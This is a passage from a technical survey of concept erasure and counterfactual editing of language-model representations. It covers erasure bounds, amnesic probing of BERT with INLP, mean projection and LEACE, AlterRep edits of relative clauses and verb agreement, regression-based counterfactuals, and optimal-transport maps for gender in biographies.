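Removing every trace of a concept also removes other information in all these experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculate how much of this loss is unavoidable. Let $X$ be the original representation, $\tilde X$ the edited one and $Z$ the concept. The mutual information $I(\tilde X;X)$ is the number of bits that $\tilde X$ provides about $X$, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows the concept. If $\tilde X$ contains no information about the concept, then

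$$I(\tilde X;X)\le H(X\mid Z).$$

The proof starts from an identity:

$$I(\tilde X;X)=I(\tilde X;Z)+I(\tilde X;X\mid Z)-I(\tilde X;Z\mid X).$$

The first term on the right is zero because the removal is complete, and the last is zero because the edit uses only $X$. The middle term can't exceed $H(X\mid Z)$. Complete removal therefore loses at least $H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$ bits, which is the amount of information $X$ contained about the concept. An edit that keeps more than $H(X\mid Z)$ bits leaks at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit it keeps.

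Erasure need not remove anything else if the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. More precisely, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible vectors, none occurs in more than one group, and the groups have equally many vectors with the same set of probabilities. One can then pair each vector with an equally probable vector from the other group and map both to the same output. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends this result to continuous vectors.

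However, the bound measures only the amount of information, regardless of its content. In the earlier example, 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, with equal numbers of women and men. If there are only four vectors, one for each combination of gender and profession, the output probabilities for women and men match only if female nurses share an output with male surgeons, and female surgeons share one with male nurses. Giving each pair its own output reaches the bound, because it loses one bit, the gender, and keeps the remaining 0.72. But each output now represents as many nurses as surgeons, so the profession can't be recovered without knowing the gender.

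If the probabilities don't match, no edit that sends each vector to a fixed output can reach the bound, but a random edit with enough outputs can. Chowdhury and colleagues do choose outputs at random in this case, with probabilities that preserve as much information as they can, but they wrongly consider the bound unattainable. Suppose half the women are nurses and half are surgeons, while a quarter of the men are nurses and three quarters are surgeons. Send female nurses to output 1, female surgeons to 2 or 3 with equal probability, male nurses to 3, and male surgeons to 1 two thirds of the time and otherwise to 2. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for both genders, and anyone who knows the gender can recover the profession from the output.

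In experiments with artificial data, Chowdhury and colleagues' method reached the bound when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information, but the concept could still be recovered. FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost much of the other information. For real text, mutual information is too hard to estimate, so nobody can measure how close a method comes to the bound.

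The best theoretical case for a practical method is in Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-d(e(X),Z)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X),Z).$$

The decoder receives the concept's value separately, so the encoder can discard that value but must keep everything else needed to rebuild the vector. If the reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is independent of the concept, the output reaches the bound. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept, but gender and profession aren't independent in the biographies. Training also may not achieve perfect reconstruction or make the output fully independent of the concept.

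The results are still strong. On BERT's vectors, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was around 56%. At about the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model that produced the vectors. With vectors from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, Obliviator could remove gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, provided it had the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects how a model represents the two concepts, not necessarily a link between them in the world. Some loss is unavoidable in this collection, though, because gender helps predict professions.

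## Measuring whether a model uses a concept by removing it

Probes can detect information in a representation even if the model doesn't use it. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al.) tests whether the model uses a concept by erasing it from the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Information without a use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. They then trained a probe to predict the tense of other sentences from each network's representations. For one network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

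Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When training started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and still almost the same whether or not tense could have helped.

Ravichander and colleagues found a clearer case in an artificial task. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters "a" and "b", and the task was to classify whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings, chosen at random. The "c" was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller representations, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information that the task doesn't require.

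### The procedure and its controls

Amnesic probing has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the representation contains the concept.
2. Remove the concept from the representation. The original study used INLP.
3. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model and compare its behaviour with that on the original vectors.
4. Repeat the comparison after removing the same number of random directions.
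5. Add the true value of the concept to the edited vectors, retrain the output layer, and check whether performance returns.

Elazar and colleagues argue that a model can't use a concept that the probe fails to find. This claim is too strong for a linear probe, as the disc and ring example shows.

The fourth step checks whether removing random directions hurts the model's performance as much as removing the concept's directions. If it does, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the concept.

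Random removal can't show whether the targeted edit also destroyed something else. In the earlier two-dimensional example, INLP erased both entries of the vector, although the second contained no information about the concept. Suppose the vector has 98 more entries, unrelated to the first two, and the head uses only the second entry. INLP then destroys the head's input, while removing two random directions removes only about 2% of it on average. Comparing the two effects would wrongly suggest that the head uses the concept.

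The fifth step would catch this error. Knowing the concept's value doesn't help reconstruct the second entry, so performance would stay low. In the BERT study, Elazar and colleagues gave each value of the concept its own vector of 32 numbers, attached the correct vector to each edited representation, and trained a new output layer on the result. If performance doesn't recover, the edit removed something that the label can't replace.

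A recovery in performance is weaker evidence because the new output layer can learn to use other information that survived the edit, and the true label may be more accurate than anything the original representation contained. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that performance can return even if the edit removed unrelated properties.

### The first study of BERT

The study tested whether BERT uses six grammatical and semantic properties to predict words. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Coarse parts of speech are categories such as noun and verb, and fine ones make further distinctions, such as between verb forms. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two properties are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

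In the main experiment, BERT could see the word that it had to predict, which it did correctly about 94% of the time. Elazar and colleagues edited the vectors of its last layer and obtained these results:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
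| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

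Amnesic Probing concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for word prediction. The evidence is good for coarse parts of speech, whose removal lowered accuracy by 32.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random directions. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but INLP did so by taking out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered it by almost 82. Restoring the removed labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8% for dependency labels and 92.7% for fine parts of speech. Both recoveries are incomplete, because attaching labels to unedited vectors and retraining raised accuracy to 97 or 98%.

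Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. Probes detected them easily, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. The removal also barely changed the probabilities BERT gave across its vocabulary, so accuracy didn't stay stable because large changes cancelled out.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, but the comparison between phrase starts and dependency labels shows that a higher probe score needn't mean a larger effect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this with a different kind of removal, disabling the GPT-2 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that mattered most for each property. The probe scores again didn't reflect how much the model's word predictions worsened.

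### Which words suffer

Elazar and colleagues also hid each word from BERT, which predicted it correctly from the context 57.0% of the time. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Accuracy fell most for grammatical words. It dropped from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns.

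The errors were the kind we would expect if BERT had lost information about parts of speech. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. This increase is better evidence that the edit removed the intended information than the overall loss of accuracy is, because general damage could also reduce accuracy.

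An average over all words can hide a strong effect on a few of them. One way to avoid this is to choose a task that requires the concept. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) tests BERT's use of singular and plural by having it choose verbs that agree with their subjects.

### Repeating the study with smaller edits

Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned that INLP's extra projections could make amnesic probing results misleading, and recommended mean projection instead. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) tested this advice in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* by repeating the BERT study for the three of its six properties for which data were available.

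The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, first after removing the property and then after removing the same number of random directions. Without any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2021 study | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, repetition | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
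| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so under the original study's rule, these two tests provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in every case, and random removal did almost none.

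Returning the labels alone also repaired the damage better after the smaller edits, mean projection and LEACE. Accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties, compared with 87.1% for dependency labels after INLP. These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in further runs.

The reversal for INLP occurs because its directions overlap much more than random ones do. For dependency labels, INLP ran for 19 rounds and produced 41 directions in each, or 779 in total, more than the 768 dimensions of the space. Many of these directions overlapped, so removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by only 629, from 739 to 110. But 779 random directions hardly overlap, so removing them leaves nothing. BERT then receives the same vector for every word and has to give the same answer for each, which is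 right 4.7% of the time.

For fine parts of speech, the repetition needed four more rounds than the original study, which raised the number of directions from 585 to 765. Removing 765 random directions leaves at most a few dimensions, while removing INLP's 765 directions eliminated only 617 dimensions. The control therefore removed much more than the edit it was supposed to match.

A control that removed equally many dimensions would probably have given the opposite result. In the original study, accuracy was 56.5% after removing 585 random directions and 12.3% after removing 738. Removing about 620 would therefore probably leave accuracy well above the 8.7% and 14.6% that remained after INLP. The original conclusion may have been right, but removing more than four fifths of the dimensions is still a poor way to test for a single concept.

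### Why the size of the effect depends on the method

The repeated experiment supports the claim that BERT's word predictions depend on all three properties, but not the original estimates of how much they depend on them. Removing dependency labels lowers word-prediction accuracy by 87 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

The ranking of the properties also changes. In the original study, removing dependency labels did the most damage. With mean projection and LEACE, removing fine parts of speech does about two to three times as much damage as removing dependency labels, although the number of directions removed is similar for both. Elazar and colleagues chose not to rank the properties because INLP removed a different number of directions for each. The pattern across word categories is more stable. Removal again did the most damage to determiners and conjunctions with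 all three methods, although, judging from the percentages, this comparison probably used only a few dozen words in most categories.

The gap between INLP and the other two methods comes largely from the hundreds of additional directions that INLP removes. Mean projection and LEACE remove the same directions and therefore leave the same information, so the gap between them has a different source, which is where they put the edited vectors. LEACE replaces part of what it removes with an estimate from the remaining entries, so its vectors stay closer to those the output layer was trained on. Once Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had retrained that layer with the true labels, the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points. Some of the measured effect therefore comes from giving a fixed output layer unfamiliar vectors rather than from how much the layer uses the concept.

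The same problem is more severe when researchers edit every layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from all layers of several language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, which also removes all linear traces but doesn't adjust for correlations between entries. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, encoding text using the model's predictions took 0.69 bits per byte before the edit and after random removal, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Predicting each word from its frequency alone would take 2.90 bits per byte, so SAL made the model worse than a method that ignores context. They concluded that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect of parts of speech.

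The choice of method can also change which layer seems important. In an earlier repetition of the BERT study, the LEACE team removed parts of speech from one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the damage from random removal. This agreement suggests that INLP's peak at layer 6 reflects general damage, and that a good control can partly make up for an imprecise edit.

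### When removal changes nothing

Nobody has used the newer methods to repeat the finding that removing phrase-boundary information had no effect, but it is likely to hold. Any extra damage from INLP could only have made an effect look larger. If INLP removed every linear trace of this information, the directions it removed also include the one that mean projection would remove.

However, the finding applies only to BERT's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and edited earlier layers, removing phrase starts had the most effect at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends had the most effect at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its last.

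A removal can also have no effect because it misses the copy of the information that the model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The first half of the vector contained 2.2 units of information, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so most of the information occurs in both halves. A probe may learn to use one half while the model uses the other.

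Tucker and colleagues trained probes with a random part of the vector hidden at each step, so that the probes would use every copy of the information. Edits guided by these probes showed that some BERT models trained for other tasks use grammatical structure, which earlier tests had not detected.

Removing the single direction found by an ordinary probe is especially likely to miss such copies. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first entry, removing its direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new probe and the model can both still read the second entry.

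Jiang trained small networks on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even, the combined result of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. On the first two tasks, removing one probe direction reduced a network's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions that INLP found reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Someone who removed only single directions would thus have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't use information they depended on heavily. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth as well as before, so a large drop doesn't show that the edit removed the information.

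As with adversarial training, the way to detect this problem is to train a new probe on the edited vectors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested an edit meant to remove information about a text's language from a model's vectors. The old probe's accuracy fell close to chance in some settings, but a new probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

Even a new linear probe can miss information that remains after removal. After INLP removed 23 directions in one of Jiang's networks, a new probe predicted odd or even with only 51.4% accuracy, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Because the edit was at the last layer, the answer must have survived in the edited vectors in a form the linear probe couldn't detect.

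## Giving the concept another value instead of removing it

Removing a concept can show that a prediction depends on it, but not how each value of the concept affects the prediction. Suppose an edit removes the subject's number from BERT's vectors, and BERT must then choose between "is" and "are". If BERT relies on that information, its accuracy should fall to about 50%, but other damage to the vectors could have the same result. Changing the number in the vectors from singular to plural gives a sharper test. BERT should then choose "are" even though the sentence needs "is", so its accuracy should fall far below 50%. General damage is unlikely to make a model consistently wrong.

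In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used INLP to find eight directions in BERT's word vectors that reveal whether the subject is singular or plural. They then reversed each vector's components along these directions and made them four times as large. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of sentences. After the edit was applied to every word at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. The same edit didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs. Editing eight random directions instead raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on those words by a factor of 53.

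Changing a concept's value also produces a vector that can resemble that of a real sentence. Canby and colleagues point out that "boy" can be replaced with "boys", but every English noun has grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to a vector without it. They used the same INLP classifiers to remove the subject's number and to change it, then checked the results at BERT's last layer with separately trained probes. On a scale where 1 means the probe's output is exactly as intended, changing the number scored 1.00 and removing it scored 0.33. The low score for removal may be partly due to the probes, which were trained only on vectors of real sentences.

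### Moving a vector across INLP's planes

Hao and Linzen's edit is a variant of AlterRep, a method from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. Let $w_1,\dots,w_m$ be the perpendicular directions that INLP finds, scaled to length 1, and $h^N$ what remains of a vector $h$ after INLP's projection. AlterRep keeps $h^N$ and chooses the signs of the components along the directions:

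$$h^{+}=h^{N}+\alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i,\qquad h^{-}=h^{N}-\alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i.$$

Every INLP classifier gives $h^+$ a positive score and $h^-$ a negative one, whatever the original value was. If $\alpha$ is 1, a component on the wrong side of its classifier's dividing plane moves to its mirror image, and a component on the correct side stays where it is. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the vector further from the planes.

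The best direction for predicting a concept is a poor guide to where the vector should go, just as it is to what to remove. In the two-dimensional example, INLP's first direction is (1, −1). The point (3, 1) is the sum of (1, −1) and (2, 2), which lies in the nullspace. Reversing the sign of (1, −1) gives (1, 3), and also multiplying it by $\alpha=4$ gives (−2, 6). The second entry contains no information about the group and has a variance of 1, so a value of 3 is already rare and a value of 6 almost impossible. If the noise is normally distributed, (1, 3) is an even less likely member of the target group than the unedited point (3, 1).

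### Relative clauses and verb agreement

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on sentences such as "The skater the officers love … happy", in which BERT has to supply "is" or "are". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". BERT should choose "are" more often after an edit that marks the gap as inside the clause, and make fewer mistakes after an edit that marks it as outside.

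To find the directions, they trained INLP's classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so "book" occurred both inside and outside a relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, where "liked" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to capture agreement itself. They then edited the vector at the gap, one layer at a time, with eight directions and $\alpha=4$.

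Error was the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". It averaged 8% in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Marking the gap as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking the gap as outside lowered the error by at most 2 points, at layer 6, but the error bars before and after this edit overlapped.

General damage probably doesn't explain the increase. The edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and editing ten random subspaces didn't reproduce the pattern. The evidence for the decrease is weaker. An error of 8% leaves little room for improvement, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked separately at the sentences that BERT had got wrong, where the error fell by up to 16 points. But BERT had given the wrong verb more than half of the probability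 in all these sentences, so any disturbance that moved the probabilities towards an even split would also have lowered the error.

At all 12 of BERT's layers, probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy, but the edits had the expected effect only in the middle layers, 5 to 8. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, which suggests that BERT represents the types in partly the same way.

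Hao and Linzen consider these effects small and conclude that the linear information only partly determines BERT's choice. However, the two studies edited different things. A clause boundary affects the verb only by determining which noun is its subject, whereas Hao and Linzen changed the subject's number directly and at every word. When they edited only the subject's vector at layer 8, BERT still chose the right verb 57.5% of the time.

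AlterRep is better for finding the direction of an effect than its size, because the measured size depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=8$, errors also rose in the control sentences, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large steps may produce vectors too far from natural ones. An edit used to estimate a concept's effect has to move the vector to where the vectors of texts with the target value lie.

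### Predicting the concept's part from the rest

Lemberger and Saillenfest use regression to find that place. They start with mean projection. Let $x^\parallel$ be the part of a vector $x$ that this projection removes, and $x^\perp$ the part that it keeps, which has no linear trace of the concept. The method then has three steps:

1. For each value $z$, take the training texts with that value and fit a linear regression that predicts $x^\parallel$ from $x^\perp$.
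2. For the text to be explained, keep $x^\perp$ and discard $x^\parallel$.
3. Replace the discarded part with the prediction of the regression for the target value.

If $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ are the weights and intercept of the regression for value $z$, the counterfactual representation is

$$x_{Z\leftarrow z}=x^\perp+W(z)\,x^\perp+b(z).$$

The labels are needed only to fit the regressions. A concept can have more than two values, and the target can be any of them.

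In the two-dimensional example, $x^\parallel$ is the first entry and $x^\perp$ is the second. Within each group, the covariance of the two entries and the variance of the second are both 1, so regressing the first entry on the second gives a slope of 1. The intercepts are the groups' means for the first entry, 0.5 and −0.5. The method sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2+0.5,\,x_2)$ for one group and to $(x_2-0.5,\,x_2)$ for the other. For example, the point (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 1) or (0.5, 1).

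LEACE maps the same point to (1, 1), midway between the two, because it also predicts $x^\parallel$ from $x^\perp$ but uses one regression for all texts. If $x^\perp$ has the same covariance matrix in every group, that regression is the average of the separate ones, weighted by group size, so the erased vector is the same weighted average of the counterfactual vectors. If 80% of the texts belonged to the group with the higher mean, LEACE would move the point to four fifths of the way from the other group's counterfactual to that group's.

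### The causal model and the text's own deviation

The method moves a vector even if the target is the concept value the text already has. If (3, 1) belongs to the group with the higher mean, setting the concept to that same group gives (1.5, 1). The original first entry was 1.5 above the regression's prediction, and the method discards this difference.

Lemberger and Saillenfest justify this with a causal model of the vectors. The concept $Z$ influences $x^\parallel$ but not $x^\perp$, and $x^\perp$ also influences $x^\parallel$. The classifier's prediction depends on both parts. They assume that the vectors with each value of the concept are normally distributed, which makes the relationship between the parts linear:

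$$x^\parallel=W(z)\,x^\perp+b(z)+\text{noise}_z.$$

In Pearl's theory, we compute a counterfactual by working out the noise from what actually happened, changing the concept, and recomputing everything that depends on it. Here each value of the concept has its own independent noise, so we can work out the noise for women from a woman's biography, but not what it would have been for a man. The counterfactual $x^\parallel$ therefore remains random, and the method uses its average, which is the regression's prediction.

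If all values shared the same noise, the deviation would carry over, and each vector would have exactly one counterpart. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this because they see nothing in how people write texts that would justify such a fixed geometric relationship. But independence is also a choice. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025), a patient takes one dose of a drug, and the question is how healthy she would have been after a higher dose. A trial can show the distribution of outcomes at each dose, but not whether a patient who did unusually well at one would also have done unusually well at the other. Several assumptions about this fit the same trial equally well. Applied to the point (3, 1), they give different counterfactuals for the group with the lower mean:

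| Assumption about the deviation of 1.5 | (3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|
| The counterfactual has the same deviation | (2, 1) |
| The counterfactual has the opposite deviation | (−1, 1) |
| The deviations are unrelated, and one takes the average | (0.5, 1) |

All three assumptions fit the distribution of vectors in the two groups. The choice among them is easier to check for texts than for patients, because an editor can write both versions of a text but nobody can observe the same patient after both doses. Saillenfest later switched to a deterministic map, which gives every vector a single counterpart.

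The choice affects the explanation of a single text. If the head's score is the first entry, the edit from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1) lowers it by 2.5, of which 1 comes from changing the group and 1.5 from discarding the deviation. Deviations average zero within each group, so with a linear head they cancel out of an average of signed effects but not of absolute effects. Comparing the two counterfactual points with each other, instead of with the original, removes the deviation's contribution and gives a difference of 1. With a linear head and equal slopes, however, that difference is the same for every text, so it isn't specific to this one.

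### Tests on edited sentences

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their edited vectors with BERT's vectors for rewritten texts. They used templates to generate 40,000 short texts, each mentioning a person in one of five moods, such as joy or fear. A program changed the person's gender by replacing the name and pronouns, so that "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" became "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". They trained a logistic regression to predict the mood from an unmodified BERT's vectors, using either balanced data, in which mood was unrelated to gender, or biased data, in which 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others were about women. They made similar data for race, with three values.

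In the table, the true effect is the average distance between the predictions for the original and the rewritten text, and the estimated effect is the distance between the predictions for the original and the edited vector. The remaining error is the distance between the predictions for the edited vector and the rewritten text. Each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities.

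| Concept | Training data | Same predicted mood | Remaining error | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Biased | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Balanced | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Biased | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The estimated average effects are fairly close to the true ones with biased data but far too small with balanced data, even though the predicted moods match more often then. A classifier trained on balanced data barely uses the gender direction, and the method changes only that direction, so the prediction hardly changes. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" also changes the rest of BERT's vector, because the names differ in more than gender, and those changes affect the prediction. They may go in different directions for different texts, but they don't cancel out because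 the average is taken over absolute distances.

The two numbers therefore measure different things. The classifier's output changes by 0.159 on average when the texts are rewritten, but this may not be because it treats men and women differently. Replacing "Heidi" with another woman's name would show how much of the change is unrelated to gender.

The match of 82.7% is also less impressive than it seems. If the vector is left unedited and its prediction is used for the rewritten text, the error equals the true effect. For gender in the balanced data, that error is 0.159, and the edit changes it only to 0.158. In the biased data, the edit raises the error from 0.225 to 0.237 for gender and from 0.192 to 0.228 for race. On this measure, the edited vectors are no better than the originals as substitutes for the rewritten texts. The edited vectors do contain the intended gender, since a gender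 classifier gave the edited vector and the rewritten text the same label in 94% to 95% of cases.

Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of poor counterfactuals causes the overestimates in the biased data. Discarding each text's deviation along the gender direction may also contribute. A biased classifier gives weight to that direction, so removing the deviation changes the prediction even if the gender stays the same. Adding a random deviation to the counterfactual didn't improve the results significantly, but a random deviation doesn't restore the original one.

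They also report a correlation above 0.75 between estimated and true effects on single texts, in the best 66% of the texts for gender. However, they ranked the texts by how close the prediction for the edited vector was to the prediction for the rewritten text. When these predictions are close, the estimated effect must be close to the true one, so some of the correlation comes from the selection. Someone without the rewritten texts also couldn't tell which texts are in the best 66%.

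### Tests on reviews and biographies

A more realistic test used restaurant reviews from Abraham and colleagues' CEBaB benchmark, for which people rewrote reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. The classifier predicted a rating from one to five stars. Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their method with matching, which replaces the missing counterfactual with another real review that has the desired combination of aspects. The table gives the average errors in the estimated effects on single reviews.

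| What the error measures | Random effects | Matched reviews | Counterfactual representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (cosine) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Size | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Both (L2) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The regression method estimates the size of the effects better than matching, but it is slightly worse at estimating their direction, where neither method is much better than chance. Its advantage in L2 error is uncertain, because the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.10 for the regression method and 0.14 for matching. A version of the regression method that didn't treat "not mentioned" as a separate value had an L2 error of 0.81, the same as matching. Matching was also weaker than it could have been, because it relied on a classifier that identified the aspects with only 68% accuracy.

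For average effects, the better method depends on the change. When an aspect went from negative to positive, matching came closer to the truth for all four aspects. Better service, for example, raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars in the rewritten reviews, while matching estimated 1.46 and the regression method 2.02. When a positive aspect became unmentioned, the regression method came closer for all four. The regression method's overestimates probably occur because customers who like the service also tend to like the food. The difference between the mean vectors for good and bad service then includes some information about food, so the edit changes both.

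Lemberger and Saillenfest changed the gender in each biography's vector and looked for biographies that the classifier labelled wrongly before the edit and correctly after it. Of the male interior designers it labelled correctly only after their vectors were changed to female, it had originally labelled 38% as architects. Of the female surgeons it labelled correctly only after their vectors were changed to male, it had originally labelled 11% as physicians. The edits recovered eight of the ten pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by swapping gendered words in the text. This agreement supports using the method to find which group a classifier disadvantages and in which occupations.

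## Mapping one group onto another and decoding the result into text

The regression method discards anything unusual in the part of the vector it replaces. Other methods keep each text's peculiarities by moving a whole group of vectors, such as those of women's biographies, so that it resembles another group.

### Shifting and stretching a group

The simplest map adds the difference between the group means to every vector in the source group:

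$$x'=x+\mu_{c'}-\mu_c.$$

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proved that adding $\mu_{c'}-\mu_c$ to every representation in the source group gives the smallest average squared change of any affine edit that matches the other group's mean. To match that mean, the changes must average $\mu_{c'}-\mu_c$, and their mean squared length is lowest when they are all the same. In the two-dimensional example, this shift moves (3, 1), from the group with the higher mean, to (2, 1), which deviates from the new group's mean exactly as (3, 1) did from the old one.

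A shift doesn't change how spread out the vectors are. Suppose a representation has a single entry, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for women, and with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for men. After the shift, the women's values average 4 but still vary only half as much as the men's. Linear optimal transport corrects this by sending $x$ to $4+2x$. A woman's biography at 1, one standard deviation above the women's mean, moves to 6, one standard deviation above the men's mean, whereas the shift would move it to 5.

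With more entries, the map also has to match the correlations between them. If $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_{c'}$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, it is

$$x'=\mu_{c'}+W(x-\mu_c),\qquad W=\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{c'}\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}.$$

Other matrices also match the covariances. For instance, if both groups form round clouds of the same size, the first cloud can be shifted onto the second and then rotated by any angle, and the covariances will still match. The formula gives the matrix that moves the vectors least, which in this case means no rotation. If both groups are normally distributed, no map of any kind can turn one distribution into the other with less movement.

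Singh and colleagues tested both maps on the biographies by moving men's vectors towards women's. They chose which vectors to move using a neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. With BERT's vectors, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.155 to 0.141 after the shift and to 0.093 after linear transport. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.9% to 79.7% after the shift and to 78.5% after linear transport. After linear transport, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

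These results show that the groups became more alike, but they don't show that each vector moved to the right place. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves that optimal transport finds the true causal counterfactuals in specific cases, including some linear models of how the data arise. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) gives more general conditions under which transport and causal counterfactuals agree. As in De Lara's drug trial, comparing the two groups can't establish that these conditions hold.

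Groups can also differ in ways that means and covariances don't capture. In the disc and ring example, the shift changes nothing, and linear transport only enlarges the disc about 4.2 times to match the ring's covariance.

### One erased point for a text and its counterfactual

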